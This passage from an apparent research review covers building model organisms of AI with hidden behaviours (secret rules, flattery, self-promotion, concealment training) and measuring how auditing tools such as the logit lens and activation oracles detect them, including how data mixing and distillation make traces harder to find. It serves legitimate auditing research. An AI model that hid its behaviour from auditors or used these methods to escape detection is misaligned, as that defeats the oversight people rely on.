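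The test covered 80 public organisms made from the small model Gemma 2 2B, which follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the base model scores 100%, the organisms scored 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning and 85.7% on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. One organism, trained to answer with a single word, gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor would learn nothing from that question, but only because the training had damaged the model's ability to explain anything. Retraining the organisms with DPO recovered much of the loss.

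Wang and colleagues also warn against mixing in general chat data, which made the reasoning easier to tell apart in all six of their comparisons. This seems to conflict with the recovery that Graham and colleagues saw, but the two teams measured different things, and the chat data in the six comparisons introduced its own style. After training on one set, 11.1% of the organisms' solutions used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model. This change in style is another reason to have the base model answer the ordinary chats.

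### AuditBench's own checks

Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the faulty data that had taught some organisms to write the user's next message, then looked for other side effects. They tested three retrained organisms, all trained on documents and then with KTO. One praises Anthropic's researchers, one gets increasingly excited during a conversation, and one promotes itself. These organisms kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's performance across four instruction-following tests, including IFEval.

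That result is better than Arcadia Alignment's and gives some support to the commenter's reading of the evidence. But it covers only three of the 56 organisms, and an average over four tests could hide one bad score. The checks also left out preferences and mathematics. Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that instruction following may be one of the less affected abilities in Llama. Their directly trained Llama organisms had lost 6.1 points of general ability before concealment training, and the loss shrank to 3.6 points after it.

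Sheshadri and colleagues also compared the organisms with Llama using automated methods that search for any difference between two models. The organisms sometimes invented facts they could not know, such as the number of parameters in the fictitious PRISM-4. They also wandered off topic and occasionally said something inappropriate, including one sexual term in an unrelated answer. The researchers consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning, but say their checks can't rule out subtler problems.

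An earlier scan of auditing transcripts flagged other oddities. When the researchers tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 new responses, each appeared less than 1% of the time. A strange reply in a transcript may therefore be a chance result of sampling, and a builder should repeat the prompt many times before attributing the reply to the training.

### Effects on auditing

Losing fidelity to the base model may affect what auditors find. Wang and colleagues tested 19 organisms made from a model with about a billion weights, using the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's half-finished predictions from its middle layers. The tool revealed more about the hidden behaviour in organisms that had kept more of their base model's knowledge, as measured by MMLU (rank correlation 0.76).

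The direction of this relationship varies. The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give medical answers biased by the patient's race, gender or age. A related tool revealed more about the racial bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage seems able to make an audit either easier or harder, but these are correlations, and the training methods that damaged the organisms may have changed the audit results in some other way. Still, someone comparing two auditing tools on a damaged organism can't assume that the same tool would do better on an intact one.

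### A protocol for testing fidelity

The comparison needs three models: the base model, the organism, and a control trained in the same way on harmless data. The drop from base model to organism then splits into two parts:

organism − base = (control − base) + (organism − control)

The first part is the damage from the training recipe, and the second comes from the data that carries the behaviour.

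1. **Set the limits first.** Decide which behaviours belong to the implanted trait, then write down the largest acceptable change on every test. A test counts as passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the limit. Otherwise a small, noisy test would be the easiest to pass.
2. **Train the control adapter.** Use the same rank, learning rate, number of steps and sequence of stages. If the organism learned from documents, replace each one with ordinary web text of the same length, as Nutter and colleagues did. If it learned from conversations, have the same teacher answer without the hidden instruction.
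3. **Run all three models in the same way.** This means the same prompts, system prompt, chat template, sampling settings and length limit. If the organism has its own template, test every model with both.
4. **Cover different kinds of damage.** A reasonable minimum is MMLU, IFEval, both halves of XSTest, GSM8K with written working, decisiveness, and about 20 repeated answers to each of several questions about the model itself. For a reasoning model, also count correctly formed reasoning blocks.
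5. **Remove the trigger.** Run the tests without it, and measure how often the behaviour appears anyway. Wang and colleagues used pairs of medical questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant characteristic. A behaviour that is always on has no such condition, so for a flatterer the most useful tests are those that leave no room for compliments.
6. **Keep one test back.** Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues both worry that builders will tune their organisms to pass the checks. A test that the builder uses only once, at the end, gives some protection.

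The control has to learn from the same teacher as the organism because the teacher's style can itself reduce performance. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on two versions of the same answers, one rewritten by GPT-4.1 and one by Qwen itself. GPT-4.1's version instilled the trait more strongly but lowered the model's score more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If the organism learned from GPT-4.1 and the control from Qwen, the builder would wrongly blame the implanted behaviour for the extra loss.

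When an organism fails this check, the easiest repair is to scale down the adapter. Multiplying its weight change by a number q between 0 and 1 moves the model part of the way back to the base model. One of Wang and colleagues' organisms recommended aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8, this bias was about as strong as before, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count. As they lowered q, medical accuracy rose from 82% of the base model's level to 97%. The builder has to repeat the strength and confession tests after scaling, because scaling down a combined adapter also weakens the concealment.

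### An invented example

Suppose a builder trains a chat model to recommend the fictitious Harrow Bank whenever a user mentions savings. All the numbers here are made up. The first version recommends the bank in 91% of conversations about savings, and the other tests come out as follows, in percent except for decisiveness:

| Test | Base | Control | Organism | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
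| MMLU | 82 | 82 | 81 | −2 |
| IFEval | 90 | 84 | 83 | −5 |
| GSM8K | 94 | 93 | 92 | −5 |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 4 | 5 | 5 | +5 |
| Decisiveness | 80 | 77 | 58 | −10 |
| Recommends Harrow Bank when savings don't come up | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 |

The organism fails on IFEval and decisiveness. IFEval has 541 prompts. On 55 of them only the base model followed the instructions, and on 17 only the organism did, so the difference is 38 prompts, or 7.0 points. The standard error is

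√(55 + 17 − 38²/541) / 541 ≈ 1.5 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 10 points. The control lost 6 of the 7 points without ever seeing Harrow Bank, so the recipe is to blame. The builder has the base model rewrite the teacher's ordinary answers.

Decisiveness is a different problem, because the control lost only 3 points and the organism lost 22. In the raw choices, the organism picks option A 70% of the time regardless of the option's content, compared with 52% for the base model. The training conversations always list Harrow Bank first, so the builder shuffles the order of the banks and trains both adapters again.

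The new organism scores 74 for decisiveness. On IFEval, it follows the instructions in 8 fewer prompts than the base model. This is a drop of 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4, which is within the limit. It recommends Harrow Bank in 88% of conversations about savings, slightly less often than the first version.

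## Checking for traces that the fine-tuning leaves behind

The Harrow Bank organism could pass every fidelity test and still be a poor stand-in for a model that developed a similar bias in ordinary training. Its builder trained it on many conversations about savings in one short final stage, which may leave it leaning slightly towards banking even when the input is about football. An auditing tool that detects this lean would lead an auditor to the right answer here, but it might find nothing in a model whose bias developed gradually.

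Narrow training data is a likely cause, according to *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025). When all the training examples are of one kind, the loss doesn't constrain most of the model's behaviour, so training can change that behaviour in odd ways. AI companies train on broad mixtures of data and tasks, which constrain far more of it.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

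In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong these traces can be. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. The researchers ran an organism and its base model on the same 10,000 web texts and compared their activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position j, they calculated

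δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the organism − hⱼ in the base model)

where hⱼ is the activation. Averaging over thousands of unrelated texts removes most of what is specific to any one of them. What remains is a constant shift that the organism applies to whatever it reads.

The researchers turned this shift into words in several ways. In one, they inserted the shift into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic, depending on the organism. In another, they added the shift to the organism's activations while it wrote. With the shift added, an organism trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

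They then gave these results for 33 organisms, built on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, to GPT-5, which acted as an auditor. With five questions to each pair of models, the auditor identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An auditor that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

To succeed on an organism trained on bad medical advice, the auditor only had to name medicine as the topic. A version trained on sound medical advice would probably produce many of the same words. Under a stricter standard that required more specific details, the auditor succeeded on 30% of the organisms with the activation results and 1% without them.

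Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and specialising a model for a broader domain left a fainter one. Minder and colleagues also compared some organisms with the raw pretrained model, so the difference included all of the developer's chat training. The auditor did about as well as before, so the traces of short, narrow fine-tuning were still detectable alongside the effects of much longer and broader chat training.

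This is good evidence that narrow organisms are unusually easy to read, but it can't show what a naturally misaligned model would look like, because nobody has one whose misalignment is already understood to compare against. A company that ended its training with a narrow stage might leave a similar trace in its model.

Newer auditing tools use the same difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) decodes it at every layer, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns it into sentences, using only prompts unrelated to the behaviour. These tools' scores on model organisms therefore depend partly on how strong a trace the fine-tuning happened to leave.

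### Mixing in ordinary data

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that lay along the shift with the base model's values. This made the organism worse at predicting its training documents in all three models they tested. In Qwen and Llama, it also made the organism better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the bias was overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing activations along unrelated directions disrupted that model about as much.

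If the trace arises because the documents are all alike, adding different text should reduce it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 web texts. As few as 4,000 web texts reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000, the auditor's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 for any model.

The drawback was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, where adding only 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the level of an untrained model but also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. Qwen and Gemma lost less of the belief, although Qwen never quite stopped producing relevant words. Training on fewer documents also made the trace fainter and the belief weaker.

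A trace that one tool can't read may still be visible to another. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare what the two models predict instead of their middle layers. For each possible next token v, they calculate

Δ(v) = ℓ(v) in the organism − ℓ(v) in the base model

where ℓ(v) is the score that a model gives the token before converting scores to probabilities. They do this throughout a collection of ordinary text and count how often each token is among those with the largest increases. The word "cake" might remain a very unlikely continuation of a sentence about football, but if training has raised its score in thousands of such sentences, the count will reveal it.

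This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method in every mixture tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training documents. Mixing therefore weakens the trace but does not reliably remove it.

Some of what the method finds is unrelated to the behaviour. One organism had learned false facts about cakes and comments in Python code. One group of its boosted tokens consisted of fragments of words in capital letters, which matched the headings of the invented documents. Another boosted token was "guard", apparently because the documents mentioned many fictitious companies with names like CodeGuard. There would be no reason to expect either trace in a model that came to believe the same things in some other way.

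### Training text that leaks into answers

Traces can also appear in plain text. Arcadia Alignment ran AuditBench's document-trained Qwen organisms without the system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus, its invented developer. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% of the mentions were judged unrelated to the prompt. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattering organism replied that the inspiration was PRISM-4's habit of combining analysis with personal praise.

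About half of the irrelevant leaks also described the organism's hidden behaviour as an established fact. If the sample is representative, irrelevant leaks make up about 6% of all completions (0.152 × 0.41), and those that reveal the hidden behaviour make up about 3%. An auditor who read a hundred completions could therefore expect to find about three of these without designing any tests.

AuditBench's builders hardly used the Qwen organisms, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the Llama ones. But even the commenter who considered most of Arcadia Alignment's evidence of damage weak agreed that the organisms' quirks were too conspicuous for a hard auditing test. The commenter thought this didn't matter for research on emergent misalignment, where the behaviour doesn't need to be hidden.

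A second commenter on Arcadia Alignment's note, from a small team of independent researchers, described a method for finding such leaks that the team had published earlier in 2026. It has three steps:

1. Give the organism the openings of many replies and let it complete them.
2. Measure the perplexity of each completion under the organism and under a trusted reference model.
3. Rank the completions by the gap between the two.

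Suppose a passage about PRISM-4 has a perplexity of 3 under the organism and 30 under the reference model, while a passage about pasta has a perplexity of 4 under both. The gap is 27 for the first passage and zero for the second, so the first ranks higher. Text that has low perplexity only under the organism probably reflects something it learned in fine-tuning.

The team found that for many public organisms, including backdoored ones, the top 10 or 100 completions included some that revealed the behaviour. Some of these reproduced training examples word for word. On AuditBench, an auditor given the top-ranked completions detected the behaviour 73% of the time on average, and nearly always for the organisms trained on documents. The team doesn't expect future deceptive models to reveal their behaviour this way, so it warns that such results may mislead readers about how well auditing tools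 work.

### Ease of auditing by recipe

AuditBench uses several training recipes partly because of this concern, and the recipe greatly affected how often audits succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate each organism 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. On average, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts when the organism had learned from documents and then had supervised concealment training, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from transcripts and then had KTO.

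Tools that read a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained organisms with supervised concealment training, but made almost no difference on transcript-trained organisms with the same concealment training. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 added tools than when it only chatted with the organism.

In one case, a tool succeeded by exposing the training data. An organism that praises only Anthropic's researchers is hard to catch, because an auditor would have to think of claiming to be one. But when the tool made it write the user's side of the conversation, the organism invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on a document-trained version and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. A model that had come to favour its developer's staff through some other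 process might not invent such users.

These comparisons don't show why the recipes differ. Document-trained organisms also confess more readily, and the builders did not adjust the recipes to make the behaviours equally strong. An organism that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, regardless of what traces the training left.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026, revised October 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by making organisms that show the same behaviour about equally often. The study covers 61 organisms made from two small chat models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and 96 more that learned from the first set. All had full-weight training, so low-rank adapters can't explain the results.

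Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: it treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favours Italian food, or brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. The researchers installed each quirk in seven ways. Three of these trained a finished chat model on transcripts, on invented documents, or with DPO. Three more did the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

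The seventh, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning stage. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so the researchers could repeat the original DPO stage, which used about 378,000 preference pairs, with modified data. They rewrote preferred answers about food for the Italian quirk and added new pairs for the other quirks. The changed or added pairs never exceeded 2.5% of the total. The result approximates a model whose developer didn't notice a slight bias in the training data.

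The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of each quirk matched. Nearly all ended up within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The quirks appeared on 0.14% of unrelated prompts on average. They left the document-trained submarine organisms out of the main results because an investigator could often spot the quirk from ordinary answers.

Four tools were then used to look for the quirks: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. By default, each tool was applied to the difference between the organism and an earlier version of the same model without the quirk.

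The OLMo submarine organisms show how much the results can vary. The last column gives the total probability that the logit lens assigned to quirk-related words at the model's final layer.

| Training | Mentions submarines when the topic is military | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO alone | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
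| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is about 20 times the lowest, although the organism with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often. A researcher who tested the lens on only one of these two organisms would think it worked very well if they picked the one with the highest score, and would probably give up on it if they picked the other.

No recipe was consistently the easiest to read. The order varied by quirk, by tool and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Integrated training came closest to a regular pattern, with the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in essentially every case. The logit lens departed from this pattern on the Italian organisms.

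The source of the examples also mattered. When the researchers replaced the submarine data with newly generated conversations, the organisms were generally harder to read at similar strength. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested this only on the cake organisms, which were already hard to read.

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data had a less reliable effect than Minder and colleagues had reported. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two, substantially raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Logit-lens scores did tend to fall, as they do in both pairs in the table. The results may differ partly because Minder and colleagues let the implanted belief weaken as they added text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength constant. Some of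 the improvement that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come from a weaker behaviour. The two teams also used different organisms and mostly different tools.

The 96 additional organisms came from distillation. A "student" made from one base model was trained on the answers of a "teacher" made from the other, until it showed the quirk about as often as the teacher did. Using different base models avoids subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained organisms, compared with 41.1% on the trained organisms themselves. For students of DPO organisms, the average was only 5.6%.

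The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data left a trace in the model. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it can learn the quirk without that style. However, students of teachers that had only followed a prompt were fairly easy to read. The comparison is unclear because some of those students also showed the quirk more often in the wrong places, but distillation evidently doesn't always make an organism harder to read.

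The researchers also tried activation oracles and the logit lens without a clean model for comparison, and both generally did worse. The organism that had scored 0.687 with the logit lens scored 0.000012 when they applied the lens to it alone. An auditor of a commercial model may have no clean version to subtract, so high scores that rely on subtraction could be misleading even if the organism were perfectly realistic.

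The study is limited as evidence about organisms of misalignment, because models with a billion weights can't do much scheming and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. Two of the quirks were also weak. The OLMo cake organisms stated a false fact in roughly 25% to 30% of relevant answers, and the Italian-food ones showed their preference in about 9% to 15%. Neither would meet the standard of appearing on more than half of the relevant prompts, so the tools may have failed in some cases because there was little to find.

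Logit-lens results from Wang and colleagues on 19 of these OLMo organisms showed that an organism can be easy to read without being damaged, so a builder has to check for traces and for fidelity separately.

### What a builder can do

The simplest precaution is to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning set. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much as possible while the organism still learns the behaviour. Mixing either weakens the behaviour or requires more training. To reach about the same strength on the cake quirk with DPO, Szablewski and colleagues needed 13,504 examples with mixing and 2,688 without. If the unrelated data are chats written by another model, they can reduce fidelity.

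A builder can also install the same behaviour with several recipes. At small scale, training on transcripts, training on documents and DPO each took about half an hour per organism on one NVIDIA A100 chip in the Lottery study. Integrated training took about four hours on four faster H100s and requires a model whose original training data is public. Distillation needs little compute, but it trains the organism on another model's answers, which can damage its reasoning. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the distilled models wrote coherently, but they did not run the wider fidelity tests that would reveal such damage. Making all the versions show the behaviour equally strongly takes more training runs.

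Measuring the traces takes less work than removing them. For leaked text, the builder can remove the system prompt, run a few thousand unrelated prompts and count the answers that contain invented names from the training data. For activations, Wang and colleagues use the method from Minder and colleagues and report the share of decoded words that relate to the behaviour. They found that only one of 11 earlier projects had fully measured anything of this kind. A useful control is a model trained on the same topic without the misbehaviour, for example on sound financial advice instead of risky advice. If a tool gives much the same output for both models, it has detected the topic rather than the misbehaviour.

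The builder shouldn't use these measurements to select organisms on which a particular tool fails, because that would bias the comparison between tools as much as selecting organisms on which it succeeds. It is better to fix the recipes in advance, keep every organism that meets the strength and fidelity requirements, and publish the trace measurements with each one.

Researchers should then report results separately for each recipe, which only requires a longer table. For example, AuditBench's text-continuation tool has an overall success rate of 58%, but most of its successes are on document-trained organisms, where Sheshadri and colleagues report rates of 86.6% with supervised concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. Since the four groups are the same size, the average for transcript-trained organisms must be about 31%.
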